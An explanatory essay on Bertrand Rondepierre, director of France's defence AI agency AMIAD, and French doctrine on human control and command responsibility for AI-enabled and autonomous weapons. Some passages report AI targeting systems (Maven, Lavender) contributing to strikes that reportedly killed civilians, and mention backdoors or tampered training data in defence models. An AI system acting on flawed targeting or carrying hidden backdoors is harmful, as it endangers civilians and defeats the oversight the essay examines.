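# Bertrand Rondepierre on the responsible and ethical use of AI in French defence

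## Rondepierre, his agency and the ministry's AI strategies

Bertrand Rondepierre is a French engineer who has directed the defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD (Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense), since its creation on 1 May 2024. The agency develops AI tools for the French armed forces, on its own or with outside companies. France has made official promises about how it will and will not use AI in war, and Rondepierre's staff must implement many of them in software. He has spoken publicly about what this requires, particularly about who controls a weapon that contains AI and who is accountable for what it does.

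Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, announced the promises in April 2019, five years before AMIAD existed. Neither Rondepierre nor his agency wrote them, which makes his statements slightly awkward to interpret, because he speaks sometimes for himself, sometimes for the agency, and sometimes restates the ministry's line. The fullest record is a two-hour hearing before the National Assembly's defence committee on 29 January 2025. The transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025), helps separate these roles, because he often says that a view is personal or declines a question as outside his remit.

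### Career

Rondepierre is a former student of the École polytechnique, the military engineering school near Paris. He began his career at the DGA, the ministry's armaments directorate, according to a short biography in *AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense*, published by the AASSDN, an association of veterans of the French special services. By his own account, he designed Artemis in 2015, a plan to give the ministry the storage and computing power needed for large-scale data analysis. The ministry launched the project in November 2017, and a government answer to the Assemblée nationale from the following months describes a secure base on which many AI applications could run. Progress was slow, and in 2025 a deputy complained that the programme, by then entrusted to Thales and Atos, had produced nothing concrete. Rondepierre admitted fault and said that he and his colleagues had probably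 been right a little too early.

In 2018 the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani delivered a report that became the basis of France's national AI strategy. Rondepierre contributed to the part on defence. He credits the report with making decision-makers recognise the importance of AI. Earlier, companies he had approached after his training in AI told him it was not a key subject. The national strategy named defence as one of four priority fields, alongside health, transport and the environment.

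He then worked for Google DeepMind until the ministry hired him on 1 February 2024. Five weeks later, in *Ordre du jour*, Sébastien Lecornu (2024), Parly's successor as armed forces minister, told the cadets of the École polytechnique that he was creating AMIAD and that a former student of the school would run it. Lecornu compared the agency with the atomic energy commission that de Gaulle founded in 1945.

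Rondepierre was still AMIAD's director in late October 2026, according to La Lettre's *Paris obtient les soutiens de Londres et Berlin* (2026), which reports that he and General Cyril Carcy, France's military representative to NATO, had won several European governments' support for a defence AI centre in Rennes. When the ministry announced the centre on 12 November, six allied countries had expressed interest but none had formally committed. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l'IA de défense* (2026) explains that the centre will work on shared methods for evaluating military AI and will not build tools for the forces, which remains AMIAD's job.

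### What AMIAD does and does not decide

AMIAD answers directly to the minister. Rondepierre told the deputies that he needs the political backing this provides, because the agency has to hire people with unusual profiles, work in unusual ways and accept that it will make some mistakes.

He sorts the agency's work into three kinds of use. "Organic" AI, such as chatbots and document processing, serves the ministry as it would any large organisation. AI "in reflective time" helps staffs understand an operation from the data and intelligence that forces collect. Embedded AI runs in real time inside critical systems such as missiles and aircraft. Senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) describe the same division in *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*, but call the middle category decision support, meaning software that ranks information, highlights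 what matters and proposes several courses of action to an operator. They add that on-board computing power, energy and heat still constrain embedded AI.

The public debate about "killer robots" is probably too narrow, because it is almost exclusively about embedded AI. An officer who has a few seconds to accept or reject a machine's recommendation may not be deciding much, even though the software does not fire the weapon.

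By January 2025 the agency had delivered a ministry chatbot, and the army had shown an anti-drone gun with an aiming aid at an exercise in the Larzac. The ministry's chatbot platform, GenIAI, offers translation and document summaries on its internal network and has reached more than 100,000 users, according to *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. AMIAD also has a project called Pendragon for a combat unit of aerial drones and ground robots, which the ministry wants to try out by 2027.

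Rondepierre has a fair amount of freedom over what to build. He can choose the AI projects he considers useful, after consulting the armed forces and the other services, and he can decide whether his own engineers or a company such as Mistral AI should do the work. The limits on his role matter more for the subject of ethics, and he set out most of them himself:

- AMIAD does not write the ministry's ethics of AI. It works with the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the minister, and supplies technical expertise.
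- It does not operate the tools it makes. The forces do.
- It does not negotiate international rules on autonomous weapons. It advises the ministry, and other ministries on request, and the talks take place elsewhere.
- It does not run all of the ministry's AI programmes. The minister had announced €1.8 billion for defence AI, but the ministry chose not to move all of it to AMIAD, and many programmes, including the future combat drone, remain with the DGA.

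The guarantees that Rondepierre says his agency, AMIAD, can give cover only the systems it works on, and these may not include some of the most sensitive weapons.

The agency started with about fifty experts already working for the ministry. It had 105 staff on 1 January 2025 and 202 in March 2026, with a target of 300 by the end of that year. Three quarters of the posts are technical. Rondepierre wants soldiers to fill about a tenth of all posts, on two- or three-year tours, so that future commanders will have seen how AI systems are made. The main sites are Bruz, near Rennes, and Palaiseau, where a research team works on the École polytechnique's campus. In 2025 he expected AMIAD to join a new digital commissariat within the ministry sometime after 2026 and still report to the minister.

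### The 2019 strategy

Parly presented the ministry's first AI strategy at Saclay on 5 April 2019, and a ministry task force published the full document that September. The speech holds the ethical commitments, and their wording deserves some care because later French statements lean on it. Parly (2019), in *Intelligence artificielle et défense*, said that France would develop defence AI according to three principles:

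1. respect for international law (*le respect du droit international*);
2. the maintenance of sufficient human control (*le maintien d'un contrôle humain suffisant*);
3. the permanence of the command's responsibility (*la permanence de la responsabilité du commandement*).

The key word is "sufficient", which Parly only partly explained. She said that weapons will remain subordinate to human command, whatever their degree of automation or even autonomy. For her, this implies that people define and validate the rules for how a system functions, the rules for its use and its rules of engagement, and that they exercise sufficient control over systems once deployed. The speech is fairly clear about who writes the rules, but it does not specify how closely anyone must watch the weapon afterwards. A later government answer to the Assemblée nationale was firmer, placing people in command and in sufficient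 control at every time and place, but it did not define "sufficient" either.

The third principle means that the chain of command remains responsible for any task it hands to a machine. Parly's phrase is easy to mistranslate as "command responsibility", which in English usually has the narrower meaning of a commander's criminal liability for crimes that subordinates commit.

Alongside the principles, she said that France will not entrust the decision of life or death to a machine that acts fully autonomously and escapes all human control, and that it will not deploy such systems. "Terminator will not march on 14 July," she added. The qualifiers "fully" and "all" leave considerable room for weapons with less autonomy, which the later French categories of autonomous weapon address.

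Parly also announced measures to support the principles, including a stronger legal review of new weapons and a permanent ethics committee. She appointed the committee's 18 members that December, according to her speech at its launch (Ministère des Armées, 2020). She also acknowledged that adversaries can tamper with training data, that people pass their biases on to algorithms, and that a piece of sticky tape can defeat some systems. She considered several AI methods too immature for critical uses and had asked the DGA to write a guide to developing AI under proper control.

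The rest of the strategy was about capability. It named six priority fields: decision support, intelligence, collaborative combat, robotics, cyber operations, and logistics and maintenance. The ministry would spend €100 million a year on core AI from 2019 to 2025 and build a network of 200 specialists by 2023. A cell of about ten experts in the defence innovation agency would coordinate the work. The cover of the task force's report, the Ministère des Armées' *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019), quotes Parly's line about choosing "the path of responsibility". In one heading, the task force protests that killer robots have monopolised ethical thinking about military AI, which suggests that it wanted a wider discussion.

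### The law behind the first principle

International humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, governs how parties fight, regardless of who started the war. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

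Parly listed much the same things as "red lines" that AI would not move: proportionality, discrimination between combatants and non-combatants, and minimising collateral damage. All of them require judging the particular situation. The duty to call off an attack looks the hardest to reconcile with autonomy, because meeting it requires a person or system that can still detect a change in the facts after launch.

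A weapons review comes much earlier, before a state fields a new weapon. The state's lawyers examine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires this of states that have joined the protocol, including France. The review covers the weapon and its intended uses, so a strike with an approved weapon can still be unlawful. In Parly's strengthened version, programme directors, military staffs and lawyers examine the question together during the programme.

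### From principles to deployment

Lecornu's strategy of March 2024 responded to a different complaint, that the ministry had plenty of AI projects but too few in service. The Ministère des Armées' *L'IA enjeux de défense*, a press file for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, counts more than 400 use cases, ranging from ideas to working systems. The stated aim was now to bring them to maturity faster and to spread the use of AI across the ministry.

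Rondepierre explains the change in the Ministère des Armées' *Bertrand Rondepierre*, an interview on the ministry's English website. The site lists it under September 2025, but it is almost certainly older. In it, he says the ministry expects to have a classified AI supercomputer by the end of 2025, and that machine, Asgard, entered service in September 2025. The French version is also listed in the contents of Esprit défense's *Hors-série 2025* (2025), a special issue of the ministry's magazine reviewing 2024. The interview mentions the March 2024 strategy, so it most likely dates from later that year and is best read as his view while he was setting up the agency.

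In it, he calls Parly's 2019 presentation the breakthrough for defence AI in France. He then says that AI is no longer a matter of innovation, and that the ministry's ability to put it into production for weapons systems had been quite limited. AMIAD's task was to improve that ability.

Lecornu created an agency with a target of 300 staff, compared with ten in Parly's coordinating cell. The budget also grew, to about €2 billion by 2030, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because Parly's excluded AI in the large weapons programmes and the later one includes some of it.

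The other new emphasis was sovereignty. Lecornu wanted France to master AI without depending on other powers. In Rondepierre's more modest version, the ministry cannot produce everything itself but should employ people who could take over if it lost access to a foreign technology. RSIS doubts that France can go much further, and points out that Asgard was designed by an American company and runs on Nvidia chips. Sovereignty in this sense also has some bearing on responsible use, because a ministry without its own engineers has to rely on suppliers to tell it what a system does.

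The 2024 strategy does not seem to have replaced the ethical commitments of 2019. Rondepierre told the deputies in 2025 that the ministry already had clear doctrine and principles and now had to apply them.

### Speed and the human place in the loop

When AI is deployed, the principle of sufficient control is in tension with speed, the main military reason for wanting AI. Soldiers describe the decision cycle as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), an idea that US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed from air combat. A side that completes the cycle faster can act again while its opponent is still responding to a situation that has passed. Le Gleut and colleagues consider a faster OODA loop to be AI's main operational contribution. In the Ministère des Armées interview, Rondepierre says that AI can, for example, interpret a drone's images of the terrain faster and more completely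 than a human operator.

In this cycle, a person *in the loop* must approve each engagement before the weapon can fire. A person *on the loop* supervises a weapon that can fire without such approval, or sets the conditions for firing beforehand. Some writers say "on the loop" only when the supervisor can still intervene, while others include a commander who set the conditions and then lost contact.

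The difference matters a great deal on a jammed battlefield. Rondepierre says in the same interview that drones in Ukraine fly in a totally jammed environment, and that AI gives them enough autonomy to reach their targets anyway. If the radio link is dead, nobody can approve or stop the strike at the time.

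## Rondepierre's position on control, accountability and trust

Rondepierre discussed the jammed drone at the National Assembly hearing of 29 January 2025, after Geneviève Darrieussecq, a centrist deputy, asked whether international rules on military AI were realistic. He doubted that France needed more of them, then turned to the role of command, which he thought people should not neglect. His answer, about a page of the transcript, contains most of what he has said in public about control.

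### Responsibility and the means to exercise it

Rondepierre takes from the ministry's principles, without arguing for it, the view that the command remains responsible for what a weapon does. He adds a duty for engineers. He said that commanders need a clear responsibility and cannot exercise it unless AMIAD gives them the means. He called this an absolute imperative, although no regulation dictates it, and said he would have failed in his mission if commanders lacked those means.

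This argument is better than it may first look because it addresses a common fear about military AI, which is that an officer will stay responsible on paper for something nobody could really influence. In Rondepierre's view, a system that puts an officer in that position is badly made, however well it hits its targets, and its engineers have to fix it.

He also thinks the forces have their own reasons to insist on control. He said nobody in the ministry would agree to use a tool that the command had not mastered. That seems plausible in peacetime, since an officer who will answer for a weapon has good reason to refuse one that behaves unpredictably. It might not hold for an army losing ground to a less scrupulous opponent, and Rondepierre had opened the hearing by warning that adversaries would not necessarily ask themselves the same ethical questions.

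AMIAD tries to meet this duty by building tools jointly with the forces. It borrows the technology companies' practice of bringing designers and users closer together, so that the context of use, the way command works and the related ethical questions come up during development. The Defence Ethics Committee visited the agency in 2024, but the agency does not write the ministry's ethical rules.

Sébastien Saint-Pasteur, a Socialist deputy, wondered whether the committee was enough, given the pace of change. Rondepierre was not sure it was his place to judge. He said the agency had worked out in detail which guarantees it must offer and how to provide them, and could now answer for them, including to the deputies. If they asked him the next day about a particular system, he could show them concrete evidence that his staff had applied the ethical approach to it.

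That is the easiest of his statements to check, though he gave no example of such evidence. Proof that a team followed a procedure is also weaker than proof that a weapon behaves well in the field. He declined to describe the agency's cyber and influence tools in an open session and offered the deputies more detail in another setting, so Parliament could probably hold him to his promise only in closed session.

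### Approving the shot or fixing the conditions

Rondepierre described two ways a commander can decide on a drone strike. The commander can approve the decision to fire when the moment comes, or give the machine a clear order beforehand about the conditions under which it may fire (an *upstream order*). Rondepierre added that the choice between them was not his to make.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a rocket launcher somewhere in a wood fifteen kilometres away. In the first arrangement, the drone finds a vehicle, sends back a picture and waits. The commander has to judge whether the vehicle is the launcher, whether civilians are nearby and whether the strike is still worth making. The engineers have to provide a clear enough picture, enough time to look at it and a working radio link. They also have to make the drone hold its fire when no answer comes, which will happen often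 under heavy jamming.

Rondepierre introduced the upstream order for cases where the forces cannot steer the drone at the moment of the strike. The usual feedback loop cannot operate then, he said, so the command decision must set in advance the framework for using the system and how it must behave. The commander has to make the same judgements, but before anyone has seen the scene. The order might name the type of vehicle, draw a boundary around the wood, set a time after which the drone may no longer fire, and require it to abandon the attack if it detects people on foot.

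An example with invented numbers shows how hard this can be. Say the software recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 2% of trucks for launchers. If the wood contains one launcher and fifty trucks, the software will on average flag 0.95 launchers and one truck, so about half of the vehicles it flags will be trucks. With five trucks, the share falls to about one in ten. Only the engineers can measure the error rates, but they do not know how many trucks are in the wood, which the commander may know. Neither can judge the risk alone, which is probably the best argument for Rondepierre's joint building.

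The engineers must also turn the words "rocket launcher" into a software threshold and test it on scenes that resemble the real one. They must build limits that work on board without a communications link, because only the software can call off the attack if the facts change after launch.

Under jamming, a commander who has given an upstream order is "on the loop" only in the looser sense, because he cannot interrupt the weapon. Le Gleut and colleagues' Senate report on drones at one point includes that ability in the term. The effect of an upstream order also depends on the weapon. Cédric Perrin, who chairs the Senate's defence committee, pointed out to Le Gleut and colleagues that somebody fixes a missile's target from the start, while a loitering munition can choose its target or come back. An upstream order for a missile is therefore not very different from an ordinary order to fire,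 whereas the conditions in an order for a loitering munition replace a person's choice of target.

However, jamming does not always force a military to make its drones autonomous. Le Gleut told the Senate committee that a force can instead give the drone a link that is harder to jam, such as the Starlink satellite network, and some drones now trail a cable. Those links also have weaknesses, and Perrin noted reports that Iran had disrupted Starlink. Still, a ministry that prefers approval to orders given in advance can pay for links that keep approval possible, an option Rondepierre did not mention.

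### Speed as a design choice

Even with a working link, approval means little if the officer has no time to think. Another deputy, Catherine Hervieu, said Israeli operators reportedly looked only very briefly at targets suggested by software before ordering strikes, and asked what AMIAD thought of Israel's experience. Rondepierre declined to comment on international news.

Rondepierre said that humans will no longer be able to follow if the OODA loop shrinks towards zero. He does not see this as inevitable, because people choose how the loop works when they design and use the tools. AMIAD builds with the forces so that the forces can always take decisions that make sense.

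Suppose that software saves an hour of image analysis while a staff is still in the observing and orienting stages of the loop. The designers can give part of that hour to the officer who has to decide, or the force can use all of it to strike sooner. Rondepierre makes a related point in his earlier Ministère des Armées interview. He says that nobody can foresee the algorithms of the aircraft carrier France expects in 2038, but that the ministry can already settle the concepts of use and the link between humans and machines.

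He is right that speed is a choice, but choosing to move more slowly may put a force at a disadvantage if its opponent does not. The pressure to move faster is already visible in the United States. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that American units with the Maven targeting system needed only twenty people to perform about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell that relied on more than two thousand. If the comparison is fair, each person is now responsible for about a hundred times as much targeting work. They will not have time to reflect unless somebody deliberately protects it.

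Kahn and colleagues also describe the Israeli case differently from Hervieu. They think operators of Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants, probably had longer to decide than the few seconds given in early reports. In their account, its use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. If so, the most important decision was made before operators used the system. Rondepierre had good reason to stay out of a diplomatic subject, but Israel's experience is probably among the best real tests of his position, and he has not said how he interprets it.

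### Do people defer to the machine?

Time to think helps only if people use it. People with *automation bias* tend to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants, while people with *algorithm aversion* tend to reject its advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Either could lead to a bad decision even when an officer is formally in charge.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including France. Participants identified aircraft in a military scenario, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The answers also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers had described the adviser as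 highly competent. The public has become much more familiar with AI since then, so the proportions may well differ today. The pattern is still a useful warning to any army that plans to give its officers only a short course on AI.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 completed it, and the researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

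This mildly supports Rondepierre's position, because it suggests that military education can help officers use machine advice sensibly. The researchers think training is part of the explanation but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also American students who were not in combat, and they were answering a voluntary survey that took a median of twelve minutes.

More worryingly, an older review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more over-reliance errors when a machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers may therefore check AMIAD's tools less carefully as the tools improve. Teaching them to distrust machines would not solve the problem. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

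Rondepierre's plan to bring soldiers into the agency should help a little, but it covers only about thirty people. These experiments apply mainly to the first arrangement, in which a person judges one target at a time. With an upstream order, an officer could defer to the machine much earlier, by accepting a test report without asking what the engineers had tested.

### Do engineers know what their systems do?

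An officer who does ask will depend on the engineers for the answer. Speaking as a technician, Rondepierre said it was an illusion to think that the technologies his agency works on escape its control. He said the engineers who produce a system know "very exactly" what effects it has and can explain them.

Le Gleut and colleagues, by contrast, write that AI systems can behave in ways that are harder to anticipate than conventional software, and that their performance can vary when conditions differ from those in training. They add that the systems can make errors whose causes "are not always immediately identifiable". The senators had heard from two AMIAD officers, Colonel Christophe Piubeni and Commandant Maxime Leiser, in March 2026, but do not attribute this passage to the agency.

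Rondepierre's claim is also somewhat at odds with his earlier statement at the same hearing that he wants to use reinforcement learning for air combat. In this method, a machine learns to fly an aircraft and operate its weapons by practising in a simulator. The engineers choose the simulator and the reward, and the machine works out the tactics. They can watch what it does afterwards, but they cannot simply read its tactics in the code.

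Rondepierre could defend a more modest claim, that engineers can know the limits of a system's effects without knowing why it made each choice. They can say how far a drone flies, how large its warhead is, when its permission to fire runs out and how often it mistook trucks for launchers in tests. He did speak of effects, so perhaps he meant only this. Commanders already take responsibility for artillery on a similar basis, without knowing exactly where each shell will land. But armies have long measured how shells scatter, whereas image-recognition software may suddenly start to fail when snow falls or the opponent repaints its vehicles. His phrase "very exactly" therefore seems too strong if taken literally.

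Some errors also start outside the algorithm. On 28 February 2026, during the American strikes on Iran, a bombing hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab and reportedly killed many civilians. Several sources blamed targeting errors by Maven. Le Gleut and colleagues use the case to illustrate what can happen when the databases behind such a system are wrong or out of date, without trying to settle who was responsible. An engineer could explain an algorithm perfectly and still miss such an error.

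### What the agency checks

AMIAD's risk cell, SANGRIA (*Sécurité, analyse et gestion des risques liés à l'intelligence artificielle*), evaluates algorithms meant for defence systems. According to Le Gleut and colleagues, the agency assesses the whole system, of which the AI is one component, including the means of supervising it, securing it and taking back control. In practice, then, AMIAD does not seem to depend on being able to explain the AI perfectly.

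This is a sensible answer to the problem of unpredictable software, because a good safeguard can limit the damage from an error that nobody foresaw. It is harder to apply to the jammed drone, where the safeguards have to be on board and the cell has to test them before launch. The test results may not stay valid for long. The senators estimate that in Ukraine a countermeasure appears about six weeks after a new technology, and they want the ministry to evaluate AI systems regularly throughout their life cycle.

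Rondepierre told the deputies that AMIAD audits tools from outside the ministry for security and "alignment", which roughly means whether a model behaves as its users intend. He said the aim is to know precisely what is inside them. That sounds optimistic for a large model. Le Gleut and colleagues warn of tampered training data, and of hidden back doors when nobody fully controls the supply chain. An audit can find some of these faults, but it would be difficult to show that none remain.

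SANGRIA's staff also belong to the agency that builds many of the tools, so they sometimes have to judge their colleagues' work. Evaluation methods agreed with other countries would give them an external standard, and the new centre in Rennes could offer roughly that. The ministry plans to open it in summer 2027 as the International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID). Le Monde Informatique reports that it should have at least 34 staff, half of them French, and that partners should be able to evaluate how a system behaves and understand its limits before they rely on it.

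France wanted a NATO centre of excellence, and in October 2026 La Lettre still reported that NATO was to approve the opening by Christmas. But NATO has frozen the creation of new centres of excellence, so France is going ahead without accreditation and hopes to get it later. Representatives of 22 nations were due to discuss how to run the centre in Rennes on 19 and 20 November, and a meeting in March 2027 is supposed to produce formal commitments. The centre does not yet have common methods that anyone could use to check AMIAD's guarantees.

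Later statements by Rondepierre about control or accountability are hard to find. None is readily available from the Military Talks that the Ministère des Armées lists for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, or from the events in Rennes in November 2026. At the end of October, Thierry (2026) interviewed Alain Droniou, AMIAD's technical deputy director, for the news site Numerama in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*. Numerama presented the tension between AI in operations and humanitarian law as one of the subjects.

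## French doctrine and the ethics committee on autonomous weapons

French doctrine allows both arrangements that Rondepierre described, in which a person either approves a drone's shot or sets the conditions for it beforehand. It distinguishes the *fully autonomous lethal weapon* (SALA), which France rejects, from the *lethal weapon with autonomous functions* (SALIA), which France accepts under conditions. A drone acting on an order given in advance would normally be a SALIA.

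Much of the detail comes from the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* of 29 April 2021. At least half of the committee's members at the time were current or former officers or ministry officials, who probably understood the forces well but were not outside critics.

### Where the line falls

According to Le Gleut and colleagues, the French position is that a SALA can identify, select and engage a target without human supervision or subordination to a chain of command. It could also adapt its behaviour or goals beyond its original programming. The committee's definition depends mainly on this last ability. It describes a weapon programmed to change its own operating rules, especially those for engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use. Such a weapon can also compute decisions and act on them without the command having assessed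 the situation.

With a SALIA, the command first assesses the situation, then takes responsibility for assigning tasks to the weapon, subject to conditions and limits of time and space. These tasks can include identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging a target. The weapon must have safeguards that protect against failure and misuse and prevent the command from giving up its duties to assess the situation and report.

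A SALIA may therefore select a target and fire without anyone approving that particular shot, as long as it cannot rewrite its mission, so the French ban is narrower than most people would probably expect. The committee cites a broader definition from July 2020, in which two deputies, Gouttefarde and de Ganay, describe a SALA as a weapon that can choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. A jammed drone searching for a launcher in a wood would fit that definition fairly well.

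Some experts consider a machine that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, because a person must have programmed it to do so. On a strict reading, then, the forbidden category might be empty. The committee tries to avoid this problem by basing the distinction between permitted and forbidden weapons on technical and organisational safeguards as well as on proper use. It also concedes that a commander might, in exceptional cases, find it acceptable for a weapon to override its specifications, but it does not say what those cases would be.

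### Why France rejects SALA

The main legal reason is that nobody can guarantee that a SALA would respect distinction, proportionality and precaution. The committee gives the example of an armed person with an adult's build but childlike features. Soldiers do not always judge such a case the same way, so programming a machine to judge it would be very hard.

The committee adds that a weapon outside the chain of command would break the constitutional principle that the president and government must be free to decide how the armed forces act. It also thinks using a SALA would betray soldiers' commitments to honour, dignity, humanity and the controlled use of force.

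The constitutional argument separates the two categories better than the humanitarian one does. A SALIA still acts on orders from the command, but the armed teenager may be just as hard for its software to classify, so the humanitarian argument is also a reason to be cautious about many SALIA.

The committee wanted France to refuse to use, manufacture or export SALA. ActuIA reported that the ministry, in its initial response, condemned any wish to develop, use or export them. This probably made little difference to the forces. The 2020 parliamentary report, published by the Assemblée nationale, notes that they saw no operational value in a fully autonomous lethal weapon.

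### Appropriate or meaningful control

In international talks, France prefers the term "appropriate" human control to the more common "meaningful" human control. Le Gleut and colleagues report that the French consider it more workable in operations. The committee leaves the command to define the degree of control for each piece of equipment and each context, which helps to explain the preference. A commander might insist on approving every shot in a town but delegate far more when missiles are approaching a ship. "Appropriate" allows this variation more easily than "meaningful", which suggests a minimum for every case.

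The adjective attached to "human control" may matter less than negotiators suppose. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, a summary of the Red Cross's view, uses "meaningful", "effective" and "appropriate" side by side, and notes that any such control may require limits on the weapon's autonomy. *The drone war*, the English summary of the report by Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026), has "meaningful human control" where the French original has only "human control". It matters more who judges whether the control was good enough, and in France this is largely the command, which also has an interest in winning the battle.

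### The five conditions of 2021

The committee accepts SALIA only if the forces can guarantee their correct use. It groups the guarantees under five headings:

- *Command.* For each mission, the command sets the target, the limits in space and time, the constraints and the rules of engagement. The weapon must never operate without this framework or be able to leave it unless the command intervenes. Only the chain of command may change targets or cancel the mission, and in an emergency it must explicitly validate any new framework. One SALIA may not give another a mission outside the original framework without the command's approval. The command must evaluate the consequences of lethal actions, and someone must specify when a weapon may keep learning during a mission.
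- *Risk control.* The ministry must analyse the ethical risks, validate the weapon before it enters service and throughout its life, and pass on lessons from its use. It must keep checking whether human control is weakening and whether it is acceptable to give the machine this use of force.
- *Compliance.* Lawyers must carry out a complete legal review whenever a lethal weapon gains decision-making autonomy, especially in identifying targets or opening fire. The risk analysis must begin with the first statement of what the forces need, and must cover off-the-shelf software too.
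- *Competence.* Everyone from political leaders to operators must learn the weapon's limits, and doctrine must state them. Soldiers need ways to keep control, including emergency deactivation if necessary.
- *Confidence.* Engineers must qualify the critical functions, meaning that they formally establish that these perform as required, and must make it possible to investigate incidents. France must keep control of the essential hardware and software. The ministry must also formally define who is responsible for what.

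These conditions set a demanding procedure but few numerical limits. The committee requires limits in time and space without giving a maximum for either. An order covering one wood for twenty minutes and an order covering a whole district for a week could both formally qualify, although the commander giving the second order would know far less about what the weapon might encounter.

### The 2025 opinion

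The committee returned to the subject on 14 January 2025, two weeks before Rondepierre's hearing. This opinion, which the French Ministry of the Armed Forces published as *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies*, covers military AI in general, including the decision-support software that the committee had left aside in 2021. Its nine principles are, in short:

1. France uses force only in accordance with international law and must have the means to defend itself and its allies.
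2. Defence is the state's primary duty, and the whole nation must contribute.
3. A just war needs just means as well as a just cause.
4. Humanitarian law and French law apply to military AI as they do to other weapons and operations.
5. Researchers must work responsibly on AI for both attack and defence, and consider the ethics of their results.
6. Military medicine must follow medical ethics and preserve the judgement of health staff.
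7. Each system must have defined uses for which people have tested and approved it, and they must repeat the checks as the system or its uses change.
8. Human decisions about using AI depend on the context and remain subordinate to the command's assessment of the situation.
9. People should take decisions at the appropriate level and report them to higher authority.

The first four principles mostly restate law and defence policy. The requirement to test a system for defined uses is more practical, because it gives an officer grounds to refuse a tool that has not been tested for the intended use, even if it has worked well elsewhere. The principle on human decisions is less specific, since it does not identify any decision that a person must always make at the moment of firing.

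The committee rules out attributing responsibility to an AI system. It wants clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution, and it extends responsibility to manufacturers, programmers and the annotators who label training data. The ministry still has to work out how much responsibility each person should bear.

The committee wants soldiers trained to recognise when an AI function has become degraded, compromised or insufficient, so that they can take over. They must also keep the basic skills of their jobs and be able to fight without AI. Commanders need a broader education so that the systems do not become black boxes to them.

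For decision support, the committee insists that people evaluate the risks and decide whether to accept them. A commander may reject the software's result, and should treat doubts about it as legitimate and verify them where possible. But the committee also wants tools reliable enough to offer "instinctive solutions" to an overloaded commander. An overloaded commander is the least likely to reject a result, so this aim is hard to reconcile with a real right to do so.

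The committee says that forces must be able to automate certain tasks against *saturation attacks*, in which an enemy sends so many weapons at once that the defenders cannot deal with each in turn. It adds that the command should be able to adjust the level of automation. The case for this seems strong for a ship facing dozens of incoming drones. It is weaker when the force is itself attacking, because it can more often wait.

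### The conditions and the jammed drone

The upstream order Rondepierre describes closely matches the committee's central condition, that the command must set a framework for each mission. His view that engineers must give commanders the means of control also has a precedent. In its 2021 opinion, the committee wrote that people who remain responsible for decisions must be capable of exercising control, and that designers must not treat them as a last resort when the automation fails. AMIAD's risk cell and its plan to employ soldiers partly address the committee's conditions on confidence and competence.

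The lost radio link is a harder problem. The committee suggests several ways to let people take back control, including constant communication, a device to abort the manoeuvre, and self-destruction if the link fails. A jammed drone cannot communicate constantly, and one that destroyed itself at every loss of signal would be useless in the conditions Rondepierre described. But the committee also reproduces a definition from the forces' joint doctrine centre, under which a semi-autonomous system that unintentionally loses contact must keep strictly to its last orders, which may include returning or waiting. Engineers could build very different drones from these two passages, and Rondepierre has not said which he would choose.

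Without a link, the command also cannot cancel the mission or validate a new framework. The most sensible reading is probably that the drone must give up whenever the scene no longer fits its orders. In its questions for the legal review, the committee asks what the weapon does when communications fail or the target is uncertain, and up to what stage the command can call it off. Rondepierre does not answer these questions in his general account.

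It also leaves open what happens after the strike. The command must evaluate the consequences, but a drone that explodes on its target may destroy its pictures, and jamming may have stopped it from sending any. Without a second sensor to inspect the wood or a recorder that survives, neither the commander nor an investigator could easily tell whether the drone had hit a launcher or a truck.

The committee asks for several things missing from Rondepierre's account of the drone, including a full legal review and a formal map of responsibilities. It also asks for documents that explain how and why a system produced a result, which goes further than his assurance that engineers know the effects of what they build.

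### The senators' case for an update

Le Gleut and colleagues think France must update its doctrine because threats may soon arrive too quickly, or in numbers too great, for people alone to handle. They note that American programmes are developing combat drones to fly beside piloted aircraft, that China is experimenting with swarms, and that Russia is giving its Lancet munitions more autonomy. They want France to develop increasingly autonomous systems for defence, without new standards that would delay it. They also want it to keep all defensive research open while regulating use.

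The senators are right about speed, at least for air defence, but their update would change less than it first appears to, because the committee had already accepted much of their argument. In 2025 it said that research programmes should remain open, with no prohibitions, because the forces need to know what an enemy could use. The French text, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, is slightly more permissive on this point than the English, since its fifth principle is that researchers must be *able* to carry out such work responsibly.

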